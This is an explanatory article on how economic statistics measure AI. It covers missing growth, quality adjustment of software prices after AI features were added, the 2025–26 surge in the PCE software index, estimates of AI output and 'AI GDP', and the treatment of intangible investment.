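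In one example, prices rise by 4 percent for 80 percent of products. Quality-adjusted prices fall by 6 percent for the other 20 percent, half of which are improved versions from the same producer and half better products from rivals. True inflation is 2 percent. If statisticians leave out the rivals' products and average the rest, they get 2.9 percent. With spending up by 4 percent, they record real growth of 1.1 percent instead of 2 percent.

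To estimate missing growth in the actual economy, Aghion and colleagues tracked the share of employment at surviving business sites, including shops and restaurants. If these sites lose share to new ones, the new ones are presumably offering something better or different. By this method, missing growth was 0.54 percentage points a year in 1983–2013, more than a fifth of what they consider true growth. Retail, hotels and restaurants accounted for over 60 percent of the missing growth.

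The loss rose by 0.17 points, from 0.48 points a year in 1996–2005 to 0.65 in 2006–13, while measured TFP growth, as they define it, fell by 1.70 points. Using payroll instead of employment raises the increase to 0.42 points, only a quarter of the fall in measured TFP growth.

The method assumes that new products come from new sites. This may suit restaurants better than software, where a company can replace a rival's product without opening an office. Even so, missing growth in the information sector, which includes software publishing, rose from 0.90 to 1.90 percentage points a year. Because the sector employs few people, it added only 0.04 points to the national figure for missing growth in the later period. Growth that statistics miss when AI products replace older software could be equally hard to see in the total.

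### Why AI might be different

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) accept the conclusions of Byrne and colleagues and of Syverson. They do not claim that errors in measuring AI materially distort headline figures today, but they argue that these errors could eventually become large enough to do so. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his other roles.

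Korinek and McKelvey think that earlier measurement errors stayed modest because digital technologies had to work through people. If a job takes ten hours, two of them for calculations, a computer that does the calculations instantly still leaves eight hours of work, so output per hour can rise by at most 25 percent. If AI can do the remaining work too, this limit disappears, and output depends on how many AI systems a firm can afford to run. They think much larger measurement errors then become possible.

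This is stronger evidence of a large economic effect than of a large measurement error. If an insurer uses AI to settle the same number of claims with half the staff, productivity statistics record the gain. They miss a gain only when there is some other problem. For example, the price index might overlook better quality, or the work might be in government, where statisticians estimate output largely from pay.

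Korinek and McKelvey suggest watching AI prices. AI companies now compete mainly with each other, so prices for a given level of performance fall almost as fast as output grows. As a result, spending rises far more slowly than use. Semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades, and their share of GDP stayed modest. Once an AI system can replace a worker, buyers will compare its price with a wage. Prices may then fall more slowly or rise, and much more of the growth in AI output could show up in GDP.

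Prices for computing power are already rising, and business use of tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is growing rapidly. Neither is strong evidence that AI is replacing labour, because computing also gets more expensive when chips are scarce, and a coding tool can sell well by making programmers faster. Stronger evidence would be firms paying close to a worker's wage for AI to do the same job, and hiring fewer people for that job without producing less.

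To go further and show that the statistics miss the gains, researchers could compare recorded real output with direct counts, such as claims settled or tax returns processed, adjusted for changes in difficulty and quality. If recorded output grew more slowly than the counts, and the gap widened as AI spread, the mismeasurement explanation would pass the timing test that it failed after 2004.

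## How should a price index treat software that has gained AI features?

Suppose an office suite costs $100 a year, and the supplier adds an AI assistant to every subscription and raises the price to $130. If the assistant makes the suite 30 percent more useful, customers pay the same as before for what they get, and the price index shouldn't change. If nobody uses the assistant, the index should rise by 30 percent. How statisticians treat the price increase also affects measured real output.

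The US agencies ran into this problem in late 2025, when consumer software prices began to rise quickly after falling for decades. They had no method for valuing the new AI features.

### Following the same product

Most price indexes use matched-model pricing. A price collector picks a product and prices the same product every month, which keeps changes in quality out of the comparison. The collector switches to a substitute only when the original is no longer sold.

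This method can pick up better quality without anyone measuring it. Suppose version 1 of a photo editor costs $100. Version 2 then comes out at the same price, and shops cut version 1 to $80 because few people will still pay full price for it. The price collector is still following version 1, so the index falls by 20 percent. When version 1 disappears, the collector switches to version 2 and treats the $20 gap between them as the value of the new features, not as inflation.

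In *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) explain that this works only under competition, which makes the discount on the old version match the value of the new features. Barbarino and Diercks are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, and Miran is a former governor. They think such discounts help explain the long fall in US consumer software prices, along with digital distribution, outsourcing and free online alternatives.

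When software is sold by subscription, each update replaces the old version, so no old version stays on sale at a discount. If the photo editor costs $10 a month and the supplier improves it every few weeks, the collector finds the same product at the same price and records no change. The index therefore misses the improvement and overstates inflation. If a supplier stops selling licences and offers only subscriptions, the collector can no longer follow the original product, and a single payment of $100 has no obvious equivalent in a charge of $10 a month.

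Statisticians can't determine the right price change for the $130 office suite from the two prices alone, so the result depends on their judgement. Under the general rules for the consumer price index (CPI) in BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, the whole difference counts as a price change if the replacement is essentially the same product or if the new features are worth little to consumers. The index would then record a 30 percent rise. If statisticians instead call it a new product and assume that its price moved like that of other software, they may record almost no rise.

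### Pricing the features

Hedonic adjustment estimates by regression how much each feature adds to the price. A common form of the equation is:

**ln(price) = a + b × AI + c × other features + d × year 2 + error**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns the effects into proportions. "AI" is 1 for a product with an assistant and 0 for one without. "Year 2" is 1 for second-year prices and 0 for first-year prices. So b measures the extra buyers pay for an assistant, all else equal, and d measures how much prices rose with features held constant.

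Take four made-up office suites that differ only in whether they have an assistant:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 | $125 |
| Year 2 | $104 | $130 |

In both years the assistant adds 25 percent to the price, and in both columns prices rise by 4 percent. The regression therefore gives b = ln 1.25 and d = ln 1.04. A customer who moves from the $100 suite to the $130 suite pays 30 percent more, but the hedonic index rises by only 4 percent, because 1.30 = 1.25 × 1.04 and the factor of 1.25 is due to the assistant.

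Now suppose that no suite had an assistant in year 1 and every suite had one in year 2. The only prices left are $100 without an assistant in year 1 and $130 with one in year 2. These prices are consistent with a 25 percent better product and 4 percent inflation, but also with a useless assistant and 30 percent inflation. The regression cannot separate the two explanations unless products with and without AI are on sale at the same time, so its estimates become unreliable if the main suppliers all bundle AI within a few months of each other.

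The regression also needs a list of the features that matter. A yes-or-no variable for AI treats an assistant from 2024 and a much better one from 2026 as the same. Suppliers can also replace the model behind an assistant, or tighten the limits on its use, without changing the price list.

BLS handles personal computers differently. Since 2000 it has told price collectors to replace older computers in the sample with newer ones even while the old ones are still on sale. Since 2003 it has adjusted for better parts by their cost, so if a new laptop has $40 worth of extra memory, that $40 doesn't count as inflation. This works because memory, processors and video cards have their own market prices, which embedded AI does not. Statisticians could use the supplier's computing costs instead, but a chip shortage would raise the cost of answering the same question, and the index would then record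 an improvement in the software when users had gained nothing.

Barbarino and colleagues point out that BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment to its consumer software index, and that BEA, which sometimes adjusts BLS indexes itself, did not adjust this one.

### The price surge of 2025 and 2026

*Goldman* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft raised the monthly price of a personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, its first such increase. Adobe soon raised the price of its photography plan by 50 percent, and in August Intuit raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45 percent. Goldman Sachs economists noted that the inflation figures included these increases without adjusting for the AI features that came with them.

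The official price index for "computer software and accessories" drew attention. It is a component of the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which BEA compiles to deflate consumer spending and the Federal Reserve uses for its inflation target. The software component had fallen by an average of 5.3 percent a year over 25 years, then levelled off in early 2024. From November 2025 to March 2026 it rose by about 20 percent, an annualised rate of 73.1 percent.

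The three well-known price rises probably didn't cause this surge, because all of them came earlier. The Microsoft increase fits better with a smaller peak in the index, in the four months to April 2025. Also, many QuickBooks customers are businesses, whose purchases are not consumer spending. BLS does not publish the individual prices behind the index, so outsiders can't check which products caused the surge.

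A category this small would normally make little difference to overall inflation. Its weight is 0.035 percent in core CPI, which leaves out food and energy, but 1.2 percent in core PCE, about 34 times as much.

The gap arises because the two agencies use different sources. BLS bases its weights on a survey of households, which reported spending an average of $34.75 on software, apps and portable memory in 2024. BEA starts from the sales to individuals that businesses report, which came to $94.7 billion in 2017, or roughly $750 per household. Households may forget some purchases, while businesses may include software that people buy for work, as the Goldman Sachs economist Manuel Abecasis has suggested. If BEA's weight is too high, software's measured effect on PCE inflation is too large, even if the price index is perfect.

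Core PCE prices rose at an annualised rate of 4.38 percent over the four months. Software contributed 0.66 points of that, calculated as its weight times the logarithm of its price increase (0.012 × ln 1.731 = 0.0066). Software makes up 5.1 percent of core goods, a narrower group, and accounted for more than half of that group's price increase. Over twelve months, however, it added only about 0.1 points to core inflation, because software prices were still falling in some of the earlier months.

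### Reworking the Federal Reserve calculation

Barbarino and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the surge was measurement error. They made two corrections, one for what the index contains and one for the quality of AI.

BEA had been using the CPI's software index, which also covers flash drives and blank discs, although the PCE category contains neither. Flash drives had become much more expensive because AI data centres use large amounts of the same kind of memory. Barbarino and colleagues checked online shops and found that the prices of the 20 best-selling flash drives had risen 69 percent since November. Blank DVDs had fallen 1 percent, blank CDs had not changed and blank Blu-ray discs had risen 10 percent. The simple average of the four changes is 19.5 percent, or 70.6 percent annualised.

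BLS doesn't publish the weights of these items either, so Barbarino and colleagues estimated them from how the index had moved with producer prices for software and for storage devices. Their estimate for the period since January 2024 is 70 percent software and 30 percent storage. Flash drives and discs would then account for 0.3 × 70.6, or about 21 points of the 73.1. That leaves 52 points for software, which implies that software prices rose at a rate of 52 ÷ 0.7, or about 74 percent.

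For the quality correction they used AI benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. They compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave them 117 comparisons in areas such as coding, mathematics, law and medicine. The newer models scored 39.4 percent higher on average. Barbarino and colleagues then assumed that a quarter of this gain reached consumer software:

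- A quarter of 39.4 percent is 9.85 percent in four months.
- Annualised, that is 1.0985³ − 1, or 32.6 percent.
- Software prices adjusted for quality rose by 1.743 ÷ 1.326 − 1, or about 31.5 percent.
- Multiplied by software's weight of 0.7, that gives 22 percent for the category.

On these figures, core inflation falls from 4.38 to 3.96 percent. If half of the benchmark gain reaches consumer software, prices in the category rise by only 1.1 percent and core inflation falls to 3.73 percent. As an outer limit, core inflation would be 3.65 percent if software prices had really kept falling by 5.3 percent a year.

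The last step in the list contains a mistake. If flash drives don't belong in the category, software should make up all of it, not 70 percent. Barbarino and colleagues subtracted the contribution of the flash drives but left software with its old weight, as if the remaining 30 percent of the category had a price that never changed. Giving software its full weight changes the results:

| Annualised change, November 2025 to March 2026 | Software category: original | Core inflation: original | Software category: reweighted | Core inflation: reweighted |
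|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.1% | 4.38% | 73.1% | 4.38% |
| Without flash drives and discs | 52.0% | 4.22% | 74.3% | 4.39% |
| Also with a quarter of benchmark gains | 22.0% | 3.96% | 31.5% | 4.05% |
| Also with half of benchmark gains | 1.1% | 3.73% | 1.6% | 3.74% |

The flash drive correction, which Barbarino and colleagues credit with a quarter of software's contribution to inflation, disappears. Under their own assumptions, storage and software prices rose at almost the same rate, so removing one barely changes the average.

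Those assumptions may be wrong, though, because blank discs hold down the average for storage and few people still buy them. If the storage part of the index consisted entirely of flash drives, with a weight of 30 percent and a price rise of 69 percent, they would add 20.7 points in four months. That is slightly more than the whole rise in the index, so software prices would not have risen at all. If the drives' weight were 11 percent, portable memory's share in the household survey, software prices would have risen by about 14 percent.

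The published data are consistent with software prices having risen 20 percent or not at all, depending on what is in the basket. The 30 percent weight is uncertain, since the model behind it explains only about a third of the index's movements since 2024. Other evidence makes a rise of zero unlikely. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) reports that producer prices for application software, which contain no flash drives, were 8.5 percent higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase since the series began in 1998.

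### Do better benchmark scores mean better software?

Once the weights are right, nearly all of the correction comes from the benchmark scores. These scores measure how many problems a model solves, but the correction to a price index should reflect how much more the product is worth to the buyer.

The percentage gain depends heavily on a model's starting score. Going from 20 to 30 correct answers out of 100 is a 50 percent improvement, while going from 80 to 90 is a 12.5 percent improvement, although both add ten correct answers. An average over many benchmarks therefore depends on how many hard ones it includes. The average gain also varied between model families, from 25.3 percent for Gemini to 56.5 percent for GPT.

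Barbarino and colleagues count only a quarter of the benchmark gain as quality improvement because, they say, the benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and probably an upper bound. They have no data to support that fraction. It could be read as assuming that AI provides a quarter of the value of all consumer software, and that AI's part of the value rises in proportion to test scores. A quarter may be too low for a coding assistant, but it is surely too high for most video games, which are in the same category. If AI provides a tenth of the value instead, quality improves by about 12 percent a year, and adjusted software prices rise at a rate of 55 percent rather than 31.5 percent.

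The annual figure can also be checked against buyers' preferences. If quality improves by 32.6 percent a year, a buyer should be indifferent between this year's software at full price and last year's at a discount of about 25 percent. Some people who use AI all day might want a larger discount. Someone who keeps a household budget in a spreadsheet might not notice a difference between the two versions, because last year's assistant could already write the formulas.

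Benchmarks can also make the correction too small. Comparing one model with the next leaves out the gain from adding an assistant to a program for the first time. For a person who could never write a formula, that gain may be larger than the gain from all the later upgrades. The comparison also leaves out improvements unrelated to AI.

In a better test, researchers would have people do their usual tasks with the old and new versions, then offer them money to go back to the old one. The amounts people accept would measure the difference in dollars, as a price index requires.

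### Costs, market power and unwanted features

Some of the increase was a real rise in prices. Barbarino and colleagues accept this but don't estimate how much.

Rising computing costs are an obvious possible explanation for higher software prices. Producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose by 26 percent in the year to April 2026, O'Trakoun reports, a record in data going back to 1984. Consumer prices for computers and peripherals were still rising at an annualized rate of 25 percent in the three months to October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). But many software companies rent their computing, and the producer price index for data processing and hosting has risen by an average of only 1.9 percent a year since the pandemic. Higher computing prices can explain a large rise in software prices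 only if suppliers are also using much more computing.

Suppose a subscriber pays a flat $10 a month and asks an AI assistant 50 questions, each of which costs the supplier 5 cents to answer. If she starts asking 100 questions, the supplier's costs rise by $2.50, and it might raise the price to $12.50. The price index then shows 25 percent inflation, but part of that increase is really a larger quantity, because she is getting twice as many answers. If she had kept asking 50 questions and the cost of each answer had doubled because chips were scarce, the whole 25 percent would be inflation.

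Market power could also explain the higher prices. Lichtenberg writes that software companies have used AI features as a pretext for large price increases. A customer with ten years of files in one program can't easily leave, so the supplier can raise the price without improving the product. The index should count that increase in full, just as it would one caused by scarce chips.

Bundling makes it hard to tell how much customers value the new features. If half of the office suite's customers would pay $60 for the assistant and the other half would pay nothing, its average value is $30, the same as the price increase. An index that uses this average shows no inflation, yet half of the customers are paying 30 percent more for what they already had. The index may be good enough for deflating total output, but it understates the increase in those customers' cost of living.

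If hardly anyone wants the assistant, the right quality adjustment is close to zero, and if it gets in people's way, the adjustment is negative. Barbarino and colleagues tested only adjustments that lower inflation. Customers may keep paying only because switching is hard. Their choices would be more informative if suppliers also offered the old suite at $100, because anyone who knew about that option and still paid $130 would have to value the assistant at $30 or more.

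### What BEA changed

The index kept rising after March. In May 2026 it was 14.5 percent higher than a year earlier, which O'Trakoun describes as the largest increase since the series began in 1977.

BEA's annual update of 30 September included a new software price index, which adds producer prices for games and hosting to the CPI. The revised figures go back to the start of 2021, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. BEA's preview said the new index was meant to better reflect the products in the category. The preview mentions no quality adjustment, and the index still uses the CPI series, which includes flash drives. If a software product gains an AI assistant and its price rises, the increase can therefore still count as inflation, though with less weight.

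BEA did not publish the weights of the three series. Wells Fargo economists calculated in FXStreet's *New inflation methodology, same-ish result* (2026) that a simple average would cut the increase for the year to May from 14.5 to 6.8 percent. This implies that the two producer price series rose by only about 3 percent on average. They also found that the package of changes, which covers legal services and portfolio management as well, would not always lower inflation and would have raised core inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points in early 2024.

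Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs expected the whole package to lower core inflation for the year to May 2026 from 3.4 to 3.2 percent, while JPMorgan expected 3.3 percent. Alan Detmeister of UBS put the effect of the software change alone at about 0.1 percentage points. This is nearly the same as the 0.09 points that result from a 7.7-point change in a category with a weight of 1.2 percent.

The timing made some people suspicious, because President Trump was pressing for lower interest rates and had fired the head of BLS the year before. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) called the changes technically defensible but badly timed. Detmeister thought none of the three changes looked odd in itself but wondered why BEA had picked these categories. A BEA spokeswoman replied that staff had made the decision solely to keep the figures accurate. Detmeister's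 comment and the BEA reply appear in 헤럴드경제 미주판's *연준 ‘인플레와의 전쟁’에 상무부 ‘지원사격’?* (2026), a Korean-language report based on a Wall Street Journal article.

In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BEA to publish the weights and release figures under both the old and new methods until the end of 2026. Either step would let outsiders work out how much of the lower inflation comes from the software change.

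The change also slightly raises measured real output. If software prices rose by 6.8 percent instead of 14.5 percent, real consumer spending on software grew by about 7 percentage points more than the old index implied. Software makes up a little over 1 percent of consumer spending, and consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so this adds roughly 0.05 percentage points to GDP growth for the year.

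## How fast does AI output grow when falling prices are counted?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by 142 percent in 2025, while the real output of this computing grew by 2,271 percent. The difference comes from their adjustment for falling prices. They estimate that the price of direct access to AI models falls by 94 percent a year for the same performance. The adjustment is more open to argument when AI is built into another product, because people can disagree about whether an office suite with an AI assistant is 10 or 30 percent better than the old one.

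### From electricity to spending

No official source records how much computing US data centres do for AI, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity use. They combine projections of power use from the research firm SemiAnalysis with the power draw of each type of AI chip and its share of the stock. From these, they estimate how many hours each type ran, then multiply the hours by the hourly cost of renting that type of chip.

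| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated spending | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Growth in spending | | 145% | 142% |
| Computing capacity, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in capacity | | 212% | 214% |

Nobody paid exactly these sums. Google owns many of its chips and pays no rent on them, but the estimate includes a rent for them, much as GDP includes a rent for homes whose owners live in them.

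Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more computing per dollar, about 30 percent more each year on these figures. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023. Korinek and McKelvey hold the rent for each type of chip constant, so they would miss any change in rents for older chips. They checked their results against worldwide chip sales, which imply that spending grew by 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. They consider the two methods consistent after allowing for geography, though the results match much less closely for 2024.

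### From spending to output

Next they divide the computing between inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, and training, which here includes other research. They assume an equal split because there are hardly any data.

For inference they need a price index. Developers pay for models by the token, a fragment of a word, and Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models. Korinek and McKelvey use these data as follows:

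- They group models into tiers by benchmark score and take the lowest price in each tier.
- They compare each month with the one before, using only tiers that existed in both, and link the monthly changes into an index. It falls by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens.
- Models' answers to benchmark questions have been getting 2.2 times longer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 leaves 16 times as many answers per dollar, a price fall of 94 percent.

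Spending grew 142 percent, to 2.42 times the previous year's level. Each dollar bought 15.9 times as much inference output (the unrounded figure), so total inference output was 38.5 times as high as the year before.

The estimate for training relies on research showing that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Capacity grew 3.14-fold and each unit of capacity achieved about 2.8 times as much, so training output grew 8.9-fold.

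The total is a plain average, (38.5 + 8.9) ÷ 2 = 23.7, or growth of 2,271 percent. A plain average gives the faster-growing half a lot of influence. The Fisher formula, which BEA uses for GDP, would give about 18.5.

### Do prices really fall by 94 percent a year?

Other indexes differ, some by a wide margin. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The hedonic index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), built from the list prices of models on sale between January 2025 and July 2026, fell by only 40 percent a year. An index that followed each model's own price, as official statistics usually do, fell by 7 percent. Zhu also cites an OECD index that fell by about 80 percent in the 22 months to January 2025.

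| Index | What it follows | Annual price fall | Inference output in 2025 if prices fell at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, adjusted for longer answers | 94% | 39-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | 80–90% | 12- to 24-fold |
| OECD | Prices adjusted for model characteristics | 58% | 6-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | All models on sale, at constant capability | 40% | 4-fold |
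| Zhu, matched models | The same model over time | 7% | 2.6-fold |

The last column applies each rate to the same growth in spending. The matched-model index falls so little because the improvement comes with new models, which launch at about the same price as the models they surpass.

The larger disagreement is about whether a price index should follow the cheapest model. If a new model reaches an existing tier at a tenth of the old price, Korinek and McKelvey's index records a 90 percent fall for that tier. But if only a quarter of users switch, the average price paid falls by 22.5 percent. Buyers seem reluctant to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and host, cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar scores, yet supplied only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. *State of AI*, another study of OpenRouter, found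 that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Either many buyers are wasting money, or they are paying for something the scores don't measure.

Weighting by use doesn't settle how fast prices are falling, though. Zhu's weighted index, which covers 56 models with usage data in 2025, fell at an annual rate of about 95 percent. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023, which is close to Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of sixteenfold.

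Tiers have one advantage over a hedonic index, which depends on the distances between benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues warn that a rise from 20 to 21 on a benchmark index may not be worth the same as a rise from 60 to 61. Comparing prices within a tier largely avoids this problem. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but one method's estimate of the annual price fall shrank from 59 to 32 percent. Leaked questions can also distort tiers by raising a cheap model's score enough to put it in too high a tier.

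All these indexes use list prices. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) decided against publishing a token price series in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, partly because list prices may differ from what companies pay under contract. The price decline may also have paused. Zhu's hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026, and the data were not enough to establish that the price per completed task fell over any period.

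### A check against the hardware

If inference output grew 38.5-fold while computing capacity grew 3.14-fold, each unit of computing must have produced about 12 times as much as the year before. Direct estimates of efficiency growth are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2 times a year for open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. At that rate, inference output would have grown about tenfold.

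Part of the difference may arise because the capacity estimate undervalues some hardware. Running a model depends on memory and connections between chips as well as raw calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A similar gap in 2025 would raise the tenfold estimate to about 18-fold.

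Shrinking profit margins could explain some of the rest. Suppose a provider spends $100 on computing in both years and answers the same number of requests, but cuts its total charges from $400 to $150 when a rival appears. Its price per request falls 62.5 percent. If its computing costs stand in for revenue, as they do in Korinek and McKelvey's method, its output appears to grow 2.7-fold even though it hasn't changed.

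They reply that AI companies earn positive but modest gross margins on inference, which is consistent with stable margins. Modest margins now are also consistent with much higher margins in the past. They concede that they know little about margins and can't rule out a decline.

### The AI island

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", meant to capture value creation that comes from AI computation rather than human brainpower. They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity, chips and human labour, and exports AI services. Training counts as investment, because a trained model is useful for some time. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. In billions of dollars for 2025:

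**109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.0 (AI services staff) − 0.4 (data centre staff) = 250.7**

The chips don't add to the total, just as imported servers don't add to US GDP. The result is about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines and less than 1 percent of US GDP. Ordinary value added includes the pay of AI companies' employees, but in the island's accounts that pay is a payment to foreigners, so the result isn't simply a part of US GDP.

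The $164.4 billion for AI services is also an estimate rather than observed revenue. It multiplies the cost of inference computing by 1.5, a markup based on limited data about margins. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Korinek and McKelvey's figure is higher, even though it covers only the United States and an earlier period, partly because it includes free use. They see counting free use as an advantage for an AI satellite account of the kind Highfill and colleagues describe, since an account based on revenue would miss free services.

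The assumed split between training and inference has little effect on the size of AI GDP, which would be about $273 billion if three-quarters of computing went to inference and about $229 billion if only a quarter did. The estimate of output growth changes more, from 24-fold to 31- or 16-fold. A change in the split during the year would have an even larger effect. If inference's share rose from 40 to 60 percent, inference output would grow 58-fold instead of 39-fold. Korinek and McKelvey offer no data to rule this out and ask companies and statistical agencies to collect some.

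### Why $31 trillion is not a size

Real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year, somewhat faster than AI output, because inputs such as electricity grew more slowly. At that rate, AI GDP rises from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 prices, which is more than the entire US economy produced in 2023 (about $28 trillion).

The $31.2 trillion is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, but hardly anyone would have bought it at those prices. The problem is milder for consumer computers, whose official price index fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to the blog Conversable Economist. A $500 laptop bought in 2018 therefore counts as $2,000 at 2005 prices, although the buyer gave up only $500 worth of other things for it.

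Changing the base year alone changes how large real AI GDP looks. At 2025 prices, AI GDP is $250.7 billion in 2025 and $0.34 billion in 2023. Growth is the same as before, but AI now looks tiny in 2023 instead of enormous in 2025. Comparing AI with the rest of the economy in a given year requires using that year's prices for both.

### Where a pricing error ends up

A wrong price for AI that a business uses up can distort measured productivity without affecting GDP, as with the rented office suite. Suppose that in an economy with two firms, an AI firm sells $100 of AI services a year to an insurer, which sells policies to households. In the second year, the insurer still pays $100 but gets twice as much AI, and produces 5 percent more insurance.

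| Dollars at year 1 prices | Year 1 | Year 2, if statisticians miss the price fall | Year 2, if they record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firm's output and value added | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Insurer's output | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Insurer's purchases of AI | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Insurer's value added | 900 | 950 | 850 |
| **GDP** | **1,000** | **1,050** | **1,050** |

If hours worked don't change, missing the price fall makes the AI firm's productivity appear flat when it has doubled. It also makes the insurer's productivity appear to rise by 5.6 percent, when it actually fell by 5.6 percent because the insurer used twice as much AI to produce slightly more insurance. GDP is the same in both columns.

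The errors cancel only if statisticians use the same price index for the sale and the purchase, and measure the insurer's own output correctly. Soto and colleagues point out that falling prices can distort measured output in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. If the insurer cuts its premiums and the insurance price index misses the cut, measured GDP will be too low, but that error is in the price of insurance.

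When AI is sold to final users, the price correction doesn't cancel out. Suppose the AI firm also sells $10 of services to households. Recording that the price of these services has halved raises real consumption from $10 to $20, and no business has a matching purchase to subtract, so real GDP rises by $10. The same applies to exports and to AI that a firm buys as an investment. Missing the price fall in these cases understates real GDP, but missing it in a country that imports AI for its businesses overstates that country's real GDP. For example, if German statisticians miss the falling price of the American AI that German insurers use, they subtract too few real imports from GDP.

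### How much could GDP be missing?

Korinek and McKelvey accept that the effect on GDP is very uncertain because most AI services are intermediate inputs. As an upper bound, they calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if the quality improvements had passed directly into final output. Official growth was between 2 and 3 percent in both years.

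A rough calculation comes close to their figures. They estimate that AI services were worth about 0.1 percent of GDP in 2023. A 39-fold increase in these services adds 3.8 points to GDP growth in 2024 if valued at 2023 prices, but only 0.2 points if valued at 2024 prices. The Fisher formula averages the two, giving about 2 points. The same method gives a little over 4 points for 2025.

These results depend heavily on comparing whole years. Linking monthly changes instead, as Korinek and McKelvey do in their price index, values each month's output at prices close to those buyers paid. The fall in prices then adds only about 0.4 points in 2024 and 1 point in 2025, even if all the improvement reaches final output.

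Much of the measured improvement in AI probably doesn't make it more valuable to users. Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. High test scores don't guarantee useful work, either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two that led its index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

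Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the gap between benchmarks and economic value, but argue that AI output would still be growing extraordinarily fast even if their adjustments were somewhat too large. This is a fair defence of their claim about the AI sector, where even the fourfold growth implied by Zhu's index would be remarkable. It is a weaker defence of the upper bound, which requires the rest of the economy to turn better AI into more final output.

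The direct error in GDP comes only from AI sold to final users, and Carpinelli and colleagues found no data on what share of sales goes to them. If final users bought half of the AI services in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, an official price index that showed no change would have understated GDP growth in 2025 by about 0.5 percentage points for a true price fall of 94 percent, or 0.1 points for a fall of 40 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because the estimate includes free services that GDP doesn't record as purchases. Training could add about a quarter of a point to the understatement if the accounts recorded all of it as investment but ignored the improvement in algorithms.

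## What if spending that builds lasting AI capability is recorded as a running cost?

National accounts can count training a large AI model as investment, but they treat much of the work that makes the model useful to a business as a running cost. An insurer that wants AI to handle claims has to clean up its old records, rewrite its procedures, and teach its staff when to overrule the model. The insurer pays for this work now and benefits from it over several years, as it would if it bought a machine.

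### Expensing and capitalising

Expensing a cost means deducting all of it in the year it arises, while capitalising it means treating it as the purchase of an asset and spreading the cost over the asset's life. Suppose the insurer pays a consultant $100 to redesign its claims process. If statisticians expense the fee, it counts as an intermediate input and leaves GDP unchanged, whereas capitalising it makes GDP $100 higher.

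In the 2000s, Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel proposed a general rule that spending is investment if people give up consumption now in order to have more later. The rule covers intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form. They divided this capital into computerised information (software and databases), innovative property (such as R&D, designs and artistic originals) and economic competencies (brands, staff training and the way a firm organises its work). National accounts include software and R&D but leave out nearly all economic competencies.

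Brookings' *Counting AI* cites research that found about $800 billion a year of uncounted US business spending on intangibles as of 2003. BEA has since begun to count some of this spending by capitalising R&D.

| What the insurer pays for | Treatment in the US accounts |
|---|---|
| A software licence lasting several years | Investment |
| Its own developers' work on the claims system | Investment, estimated from wages |
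| Research on a new model | Investment, if the R&D surveys pick it up |
| Organising its own claims records | Mostly a running cost, but investment from 2028 |
| Training claims staff | Running cost |
| Redesigning the claims process | Running cost |
| An AI subscription paid by the month | Running cost, correctly, because the insurer uses up the service within the month |

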